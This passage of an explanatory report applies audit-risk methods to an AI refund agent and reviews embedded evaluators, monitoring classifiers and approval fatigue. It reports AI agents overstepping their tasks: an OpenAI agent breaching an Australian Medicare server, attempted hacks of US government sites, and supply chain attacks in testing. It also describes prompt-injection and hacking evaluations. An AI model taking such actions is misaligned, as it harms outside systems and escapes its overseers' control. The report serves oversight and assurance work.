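| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Elaborate deception, such as collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself |
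| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; the computing hardware; sites, at short notice | Several independent audit teams; physical tests of hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Evasion methods unknown even to well-funded designers of the checks |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is one of the documents an AAL-2 auditor would check.

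The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than about a year behind the best. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which might be defined as those that in the past year have released a system within three months of the state of the art. It leaves open who should have to meet AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest levels, which were not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. It estimates that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. AAL-4 could be used to check an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other might cheat.

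AAL-1 is rightly called "limited assurance". The paper's sample conclusion for that level is that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. ISAE 3000 prescribes this negative form for limited assurance, and the paper acknowledges that such work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. The sample conclusion for AAL-2 is a positive statement that the auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure.

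The levels don't come with probabilities, so they can't be compared directly with B/(B + L). The paper's closest statement is that an AAL-3 conclusion is "highly likely to be true". The levels are more useful for deciding whom to trust. AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception, so they suit cases where the company has little reason to cheat. The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale if the manager who wants the grant also chooses which records the assessor sees.

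The retailer could not sensibly buy even the lowest level of assurance, AAL-1. The paper's rough estimate for an AAL-1 audit is $300,000 to $600,000, at least three times the $90,000 the retailer hopes to save. Its estimates are $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the levels above.

### Who assesses AI developers now

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while its developer is using it internally. Such tests also don't examine the procedures around the model, so they can't show, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. In autumn 2026, two leading developers let outside assessors work inside their companies.

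Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so outsiders who can see the information should publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic gave the six METR staff equipment and workspace but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

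Redaction can still remove much of the evidence behind an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, readers have to rely largely on METR's reputation for conclusions that METR may have based on months of documents and conversations.

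An assessor can also agree with a company's conclusion and still find that the company has not supported it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered the evidence inadequate to establish it. Under a rule that requires a stated level of assurance, approval in such a case would have to wait for better evidence, however likely the claim is to be true.

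OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

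Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, for which the public has the fewest other sources. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

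Apollo has a different restriction, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors, but argues that the pilots fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

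Deeper access doesn't make an assessor independent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and because, as METR discloses, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is hard to answer while METR's access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. It matters more to readers who expect METR to stop Anthropic from doing something than to those who want METR's findings.

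Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has the more basic worry that the science isn't yet good enough to support talk of "auditing" AI developers. A financial auditor can compare a reported figure with an accounting rule, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on a company's alignment tests may simply have learned how to do so. Even an assessor with complete access and no ties to the company would still have to judge how much such evidence is worth.

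## Rating the risk before any safeguards

Once the retailer has settled its limits and assurance level, it can start estimating the risks in the audit-risk model. The first is inherent risk, the chance of a material failure if the agent had no safeguards. An agent can do harm with anything it has access to, whether or not its job requires it, so a manager can't assume this risk is low because the agent "only does refunds".

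### Listing what the agent can do

The assessor should start by listing every class of action that the agent's tools and credentials make possible. The refund agent can look up orders, write to customers, and pay or refuse refunds. Its credentials for the payment system also permit bulk payment runs, in which a single instruction pays everyone on a list. Refunds don't require bulk runs, but the engineer who set up the agent copied an accounts clerk's access and never removed the permissions it didn't need.

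The assessor has to draw up the list as if there were no safeguards. The $200 cap and the order match belong under control risk, and an assessor who also uses them to lower inherent risk counts them twice. In the earlier calculation, with inherent risk at 100%, the retailer could accept a 33% chance that its sample misses a material failure. An assessor who lowers inherent risk to 50% because of the same safeguards will accept a 67% chance.

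Instructions count as safeguards too. An agent told never to start a bulk run still has permission to start one, so bulk runs stay on the list. Removing that permission from the agent's credentials takes bulk runs off the list, and then nobody has to test whether the agent obeys the instruction.

### Rating each class of action

The assessor then rates each class of action on five factors. Severity is how much harm one action can do, and reach is how many people or systems it can affect. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the action, and speed is how quickly the harm builds up. Exposure to hostile input is how easily an outsider can influence what the agent does. Anthropic warns of "prompt injection", an attack that tricks a model into harmful actions it would otherwise avoid. A fraudster could try this on the refund agent by hiding an instruction in a complaint.

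| Action | Severity | Reach | Reversibility | Speed | Exposure to hostile input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Low | One customer | Good, unless the details leak | Seconds | Medium: people can pose as someone else |
| Refuse a refund | Low | One customer | Good, if the customer complains | Seconds | Low: a fraudster gains nothing |
| Pay one refund | Medium, since no cap applies | One payment | Partial: fraudsters keep the money | Seconds | High: claimants write what the agent reads |
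| Start a bulk payment run | Very high | Everyone on the list | Poor once the money has left | Minutes | High: the agent reads the same complaints |

Averaging the five ratings would be a mistake, because a low risk on one factor doesn't offset a severe risk on another. The factors also interact. The agent normally pays out about $7,000 an hour, day and night. If a fault made every payment wrong, the loss would pass the $50,000 materiality threshold in just over seven hours, so a failure that began in the evening could be material before anyone came to work.

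### Anthropic's ratings of a million actions

Anthropic rated agents' actions on a much larger scale in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its model Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message. Claude itself scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and judged whether it could be undone and whether a person was involved.

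Most of the calls were low-risk. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%).

But 0.8% of a million calls is still 8,000 irreversible actions. Most were probably minor, since Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, but if one in a thousand did serious damage, there would be eight serious and irreversible harms. The percentage also depends on how many harmless calls an agent makes alongside the risky ones. If the refund agent looks up nine records for every payment it makes, 90% of its calls are harmless no matter how much damage its payments do.

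An assessor can't use these figures as inherent-risk ratings, because they describe agents that mostly had safeguards already. Customers may well have kept their agents away from the most dangerous actions. The 73% is also an upper bound, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Claude also couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, which makes agents look more dangerous than they are. Anthropic thinks that many of the riskiest-looking calls, including apparent thefts of data, came from security evaluations. It uses the scores to compare actions with each other and puts little weight on any single score.

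For a decision about autonomy, the most serious limitation is that Claude rated each call in isolation, because Anthropic had no reliable way to link its customers' calls into complete sessions. Looking up an address and sending an email are each harmless, but an agent that can do both could email the address to a stranger. Anthropic also left out groups of similar actions that had too few calls or customers, so the rarest uses don't appear in its results. An assessor who knows the agent can do better by adding dangerous combinations of actions to the list and rating each one as a single action.

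The sample is from late 2025 and early 2026, and how people use agents is changing fast. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a British government study in which tools that take actions grew from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use in 16 months.

### What the agent can do and what it tends to do

The five factors describe how bad an action could be. How likely the agent is to take that action depends partly on its tendencies, which require different evidence from its abilities. Testers look for abilities by switching off the agent's safeguards and pushing it to succeed, and one success is enough to prove an ability. To measure tendencies, they have to observe how often the agent misbehaves in ordinary work, or in tasks that give it a reason to misbehave.

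A model's ability to cause harm can increase while its inclination to overstep decreases. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against real software and hardware. The newer model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17%, although neither model solved any in the top category. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was assigned to do. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0.0%.

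That 0.0% covers only the situations OpenAI tried. In independent tests, GPT-6 Astra did exceed its scope, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A supply chain attack targets software that many other programs rely on, so one successful attack can spread widely.

The agent's proposals from the supervised months, before the clerk changed them, give the retailer some good evidence of the agent's tendencies. If the agent has never proposed a bulk payment run, that is a reason to think it unlikely to start one by mistake. It is a much weaker reason to think a fraudster couldn't make it start one, because such an attack aims to make the agent do something it doesn't normally do. Where exposure to hostile input is high, the assessor should base the rating on what the agent can do.

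### The same permissions with a more capable model

A permission can become riskier without anyone changing it, because a newer model may be able to do more with the same access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

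The change was quick. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's attack on a smaller network only in April. AISI estimated that this attack would take a human 20 hours. The smaller network was weakly defended and had a deliberate way in, whereas Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted route, and the models were given only a goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they devised experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal.

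AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results are a poor guide to the public versions but suit a rating of inherent risk. The network had automated protection but no staff watching for intruders, and Zorz notes that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. A well-staffed company would be harder to attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though its network had no defenders either, so the missing staff don't explain the gap between the models. Because AISI told the models to break in, the test measured only their ability to do so.

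How much a better model changes the retailer's risk depends on the agent's tools. If the agent can only enter an order number and an amount into a form, better hacking skills add little risk. If it can run code on a machine inside the company's network, a new model could get into the payroll system. The same upgrade might also reduce ordinary refund errors, so the risk rating for single refunds could fall while the rating for everything else rises. The assessor should therefore redo the ratings whenever the model changes, even if its permissions stay the same.

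### Harm outside the assigned task

For an agent that can run code and use the internet, even a complete list of permissions can understate the possible harm. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents released in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password.

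The agent retrieved non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, personal information or login details. The direct damage seems to have been small, but the prime minister expressed "extreme concern" (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*), and the breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law.

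An assessor who rated the task would have found almost no risk, since researching health spending mostly means reading published statistics. The danger came from combining internet access with the ability to break into a server. Rating an average run would also have missed it, because OpenAI found the breach only in a later review of billions of runs. OpenAI had noted the incident by August 12 but did not email the Australian agency until September 10, 12 weeks after the breach. Nobody can reverse harm they don't know about, so an assessor should rate reversibility partly by how long a failure could go unnoticed.

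Other OpenAI agents went beyond their tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described a July case in which models taking a test of hacking ability accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that agents apparently from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education site. In October OpenAI disclosed two more incidents that it rated "critical", which had happened months earlier (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

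These cases come from training and testing inside an AI developer, where agents often have fewer safeguards than a retailer's agent would. The cases are most relevant to agents with similar freedom. If the refund agent can browse the web or run code, its list should include the outside systems it could reach. If it doesn't need those tools, the retailer should remove them.

### When to set inherent risk at 100%

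Auditors can set inherent risk at 100% and rely on controls and tests to bring audit risk down. The retailer should follow this cautious default unless it has good evidence of how the agent behaves without safeguards that supports a lower figure. It should also use 100% when outsiders can influence the action, when the model or tools have changed since it collected the evidence, or when a single action could cause a material loss.

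A lower figure would be reasonable for an agent that sorts complaints into folders, if a whole month of bad sorting would cost only a few thousand dollars. This is because the total possible loss is small, not because the agent sorts individual complaints accurately.

The refund agent doesn't qualify. Suppose its proposals from the supervised months, before the order match or the clerk corrected them, contain errors worth 1.5% of the money. Those errors would come to $75,000 a month, well above the $50,000 that counts as material. Claimants who know that no clerk is checking may also try harder to cheat. The retailer should therefore set inherent risk at 100%.

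This figure covers the chance of a material failure but not its size. A month with $75,000 of wrong refunds counts as one material failure, and so does a bulk payment run that empties the company's account. The retailer should assess bulk payments separately or, better, replace the agent's credentials with ones that allow only single refunds. If its payment provider doesn't offer narrower credentials, the bulk permission has to stay on the list, even though the agent has never used it.

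## Testing the safeguards before relying on them

Even if the refund agent's payment cap and order match work perfectly, control risk is rated at 100% until someone tests them. Auditors can rate it lower under the PCAOB's *AS 2301* only if they have enough evidence that the controls are well designed and worked throughout the period in which the auditors rely on them.

A safeguard can fall short in its design or in its operation. The order match checks that the order exists, that the customer paid at least the amount of the refund and that nobody has refunded it already. Even if these checks always work, they don't establish whether a vase arrived broken, which is a gap in the design. The match fails in operation if the software doesn't do what its designers intended, for example if it skips every order placed through the retailer's old website.

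The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually provide. From least to most, they are asking the staff, watching the control at work, inspecting its records, and carrying out the control again. Asking the staff is never enough by itself. To test the cap, the assessor could ask an engineer whether it is switched on, look at the settings, or submit a $201 refund to a test copy of the payment system and see what happens.

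A clean record cannot replace such tests. Under the standard, auditors may not conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts. A month without duplicate refunds may mean that the order match blocked them all, or that no customer asked twice. The assessor has to submit duplicate requests to find out which.

### Fixed limits, automated review and human approval

Software enforces the fixed $200 payment cap and either rejects a $201 refund or doesn't, so a few well-chosen tests provide good evidence. The assessor should try amounts on both sides of the limit and check that the cap also covers bulk payment runs. Auditors generally expect an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, provided the company controls who can change the software. If the agent's credentials let it change the limit, the cap is only as reliable as the agent.

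A fixed limit also works no matter why the agent fails. Anthropic, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), gives the example of a password that never enters the agent's working environment. The agent can't leak it by mistake, through misplaced ingenuity or because an attacker tricked it. But limits work only if people set them correctly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures at the boundaries of Anthropic's own products led the company to revise their designs.

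Fixed limits can't settle questions of judgement, such as whether a customer's story is plausible. For those, a company can use a person or a classifier, meaning a second AI model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. Either will sometimes be wrong, so the assessor needs a large enough sample of decisions to estimate how often.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it requests approval before most of these actions, and users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

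That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic's better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they stop to read. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

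The requests can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. Earlier research on permission prompts in general, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), also found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and may not understand the requests they see.

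Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off, so they aren't asked to approve commands. If dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, human approval would miss 25% of them even if users caught every one in the other sessions.

The retailer's clerks work under similar conditions. Five clerks sharing 100,000 refunds a month would have about half a minute for each. The retailer could test them by slipping known wrong refunds into their queue without warning and counting how many they stop. Anthropic ran a similar test with programmers.

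### Anthropic's decision to replace routine approval

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would start new sessions in "auto mode" by default on several plans. In this mode, some low-risk actions go ahead automatically and a classifier reviews most of the rest. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. The change grants autonomy on a very large scale, since it covers everyone on those plans who hasn't chosen another setting.

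Anthropic released the feature in stages. It began as a research preview on the Team plan, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On August 14 it became the default for the Pro, Max and Team plans, while enterprise customers still had to switch it on. In October, Anthropic announced that the feature would become the default in most Claude apps on those three plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, newer versions of Claude Code use it by default on every plan. Users can return to manual approval, and Claude Code does so automatically after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

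The main evidence for the August decision was a controlled study. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving the request did no damage.

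The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. An assessor who tested human reviewers only in their first few minutes would therefore overrate them.

Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

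This comparison is weaker than the controlled study because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often, perhaps because those sessions ran longer, serious harm would be equally common in both modes.

Apollo Research tested the classifier against synthetic attacks, which are deliberately more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested it with others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

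The 7% slightly understates the new version's miss rate because it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to make the improvements. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, the new version missed about 8%. The new misses illustrate why auditors require fresh evidence after a significant change to a control, even one that is an improvement overall.

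Another test was less informative about the classifier. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with auto mode and other safeguards off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, so the classifier had little left to stop.

### What a second layer adds

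A cautious company might want both a classifier and a human reviewer. Anthropic's study can be used to estimate how well the two would work together. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier allowed.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
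| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A dangerous command gets through both layers only if both miss it. That happened with 110 commands, or 10.4%.

An assessor who knew only the two separate miss rates might multiply them. The classifier missed 11.0% and the testers missed 86.4%, which gives 9.5%, or about 100 commands. This assumes that the testers were as good at spotting the commands the classifier missed as they were at spotting the others. In fact they stopped only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% overall. Some commands presumably looked harmless to both. The correct calculation uses the testers' miss rate on the commands that had already passed the classifier:

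11.0% × 94.8% = 10.4%

If the 1,053 results were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic's article leaves out how many different commands the study used. If there were only a few, one or two unusual commands could account for the gap.

Multiplying the separate miss rates causes only a small error here because the testers stopped so few dangerous commands. With better reviewers, the error could be serious. If reviewers stopped 80% of dangerous commands overall but only 40% of those the classifier missed, multiplying would predict that 2.2% of dangerous commands get through, when the true figure would be 6.6%. The other factors in the audit-risk model can be dependent in the same way.

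Most of the protection in the table comes from the classifier. There are 910 misses with the testers alone, 116 with the classifier alone, and 110 with both. Anthropic therefore gave up little protection by dropping routine human approval, as long as its users are about as inattentive as the testers.

Even then, these figures describe two layers working separately. A person who knows that a classifier has already checked a command might read it less carefully, or might read it more carefully because they see only a few doubtful commands a day instead of hundreds. A company that plans to combine the two layers should test them together.

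### Safer than manual review, but safe enough?

Anthropic was measuring its own product and had a commercial reason to want a good result. It reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* tells auditors of a company's internal controls not to use the work of people with low objectivity, however competent they are. The outside firms' involvement makes Anthropic's evidence more credible, but Anthropic arranged their work and reported the results. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

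The comparison also depends on the reviewers. The testers were working on somebody else's code in a study environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own database is at risk. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, but their success rate was only 13.6%, so a motivated reviewer could do much better.

Anthropic made a similar point in its March 2026 article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which described an earlier version of the classifier. The company wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

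Even a fair comparison with manual review would show only which option is safer, not whether it is safe enough. If an agent attempts ten dangerous commands a year, the study's rates imply that human reviewers would let through between eight and nine and the classifier about one. One may be acceptable if the worst result is a lost afternoon's work, but not if it is a deleted customer database. More autonomy can also lead people to give the agent more work. If the agent then attempted nearly eight times as many dangerous commands, the classifier would let through as many as human reviewers did before the increase.

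### Why the miss rates range from 7% to 81%

The classifier's measured miss rate depends heavily on the test. In March, Anthropic reported that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The 11% miss rate from the August study falls within that range, so the two figures don't show that the classifier improved. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude any that nobody noticed.

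Independent researchers tested harder cases, in which the goal is clear but the limits are not. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 such tasks, such as a request to clean up files that doesn't specify whose. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and two competitors.

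| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Actions it should have blocked | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Actions outside the intended limits of ambiguous tasks | 81%, or 70% of those the classifier reviewed |
| Apollo Research, published in August | Synthetic attacks | 12% before strengthening, 7% after |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
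| Yang and colleagues, November | 24 actions outside the intended limits of ambiguous tasks | 54% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to the different workloads. Their tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so 81% is a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. It is a better estimate for a company whose staff often give vague instructions.

Yang and colleagues investigated why the checkers failed. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checkers had no rule to enforce. After the researchers added the missing rules and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it wrongly blocked fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules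 stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Switching to a stronger checking model did not reliably help.

The researchers took the added rules from the test's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real company's instructions rarely are. The sample for Claude Code was also small, and its checker was inconsistent. The checker missed 13 of the 24 actions in the original runs, then 10 and 16 when the researchers resubmitted them. An assessor who ran the test once could have reported a miss rate as low as 42% or as high as 67%.

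The retailer can apply this finding at little cost by writing down its clerks' unwritten rules, which may do more good than paying for a better model. If its policy requires refunds for damaged goods but omits a 30-day limit that the clerks have always applied, no automated check will enforce that limit.

The retailer would also have to decide how many legitimate refunds it is willing to delay. Anthropic's March classifier ran a quick filter, then a slower review of whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the actions it should have blocked. Adding the slower review reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. At those rates, the retailer would wrongly delay about 8,500 refunds a month with the filter alone and about 400 with both steps.

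### The refund agent's control risk

Control risk in the audit-risk model depends on whether the month's wrong payments reach $50,000, so the retailer can't substitute a miss rate, which counts single actions. If the agent proposes $75,000 of wrong payments and the safeguards stop half, the remaining $37,500 is not material. But if a fraud ring submits $600,000 of false claims, safeguards that stop 90% still let through $60,000, which is material.

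The assessor therefore lists the ways wrong payments could reach $50,000 and simulates each one in a test copy of the payment system, without the clerk. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Cause of a material loss | Estimated share of material failures | Do the cap and order match keep the loss below $50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds the same orders twice | 20% | Yes |
| It refunds more than customers paid | 15% | Yes |
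| It pays claims for orders that don't exist | 15% | Yes |
| Customers falsely report damaged goods | 30% | No, because the orders and amounts are genuine |
| The agent misreads the rules on late or worn returns | 20% | No, because the match doesn't check these rules |

The safeguards stop the causes that account for half of the material failures, so the assessor sets control risk at 50%.

The tests provide good evidence for the last column, but the retailer estimated the shares in the middle from the supervised months, when false claims still had to get past a clerk. If false damage reports double once the clerk is gone and the other causes stay the same, control risk rises to about 62%, even though the cap and the match work as before.

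The assessor should also repeat the simulations during the three-month grant, because February's results don't prove that the safeguards will still work in May. The checks are automatic, so the retailer can rerun them every night and after every change to the payment system. If a check fails, control risk for the losses it was supposed to prevent returns to 100% until the retailer has repaired and retested the check.

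## Working out how much testing is needed

The retailer has set inherent risk at 100% and control risk at 50%. If it leaves out the comparison with the warehouse log for now, the audit-risk formula gives a TD of 10%, the allowable risk that the sample misses a material failure. The retailer must then use that 10% to work out how many refunds to test.

### The number of clean trials

Suppose a share p of the payments is wrong. A payment drawn at random has a 1 − p chance of being right, and n independent draws have a (1 − p)^n chance of all being right. If 5% of the payments are wrong, ten draws will all be right about 60% of the time, so ten correct payments are weak evidence that fewer than 5% are wrong. But 59 draws will all be right less than 5% of the time, so an assessor who finds no errors in 59 draws can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the payments are wrong.

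Setting (1 − p)^n equal to the allowable risk and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = ln(TD) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the sample needed for 95% confidence is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 90% confidence, the sample needed is about 2.3/p.

The formula matches an example in the PCAOB's sampling standard. With a tolerable rate of 5% and no deviations in 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low. The formula gives 59 items. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no deviations 4.6% of the time. Under the standard, two or more deviations may make the risk unacceptable, which is consistent with the 42% chance of finding two or fewer at that rate. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, but the chance of finding one or fewer is 19%.

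The formula does not include the number of payments in the population. The PCAOB likewise notes that population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. A retailer with ten million refunds does not need a larger sample than one with 100,000.

The formula requires independent trials. Drawing at random from a list of past payments meets this requirement, even if the agent made all its mistakes in one afternoon. Running the agent on new test cases takes more care, because running the refund agent 60 times on the same complaint is closer to one trial than to 60. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents without seeing inside them, starts every run from a freshly drawn situation so that no two runs share hidden conditions.

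### Sampling dollars instead of refunds

The retailer's limit is 0.5% of the money, but an ordinary random sample gives a $5 refund the same weight as a $200 one. Auditors solve this with monetary-unit sampling. They treat the $5 million as five million separate dollars, draw dollars at random and examine the refund each one belongs to. A $200 refund is then four times as likely to be drawn as a $50 refund, and the share of wrong dollars in the sample can be used to estimate the share of the money that is wrong.

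The assessor lists the refunds with a running total, then starts at a random point and picks the refund that contains each 8,000th dollar or so. Any refund larger than that interval is certain to be in the sample.

No sample of payments can reveal wrongful refusals, and sampling by dollar also makes underpayments hard to find. A customer who received $5 instead of $50 is much less likely to be in the sample than one who received the full amount. To test for both, the assessor needs a second sample, drawn from the claims customers submitted.

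### The refund agent's sample size

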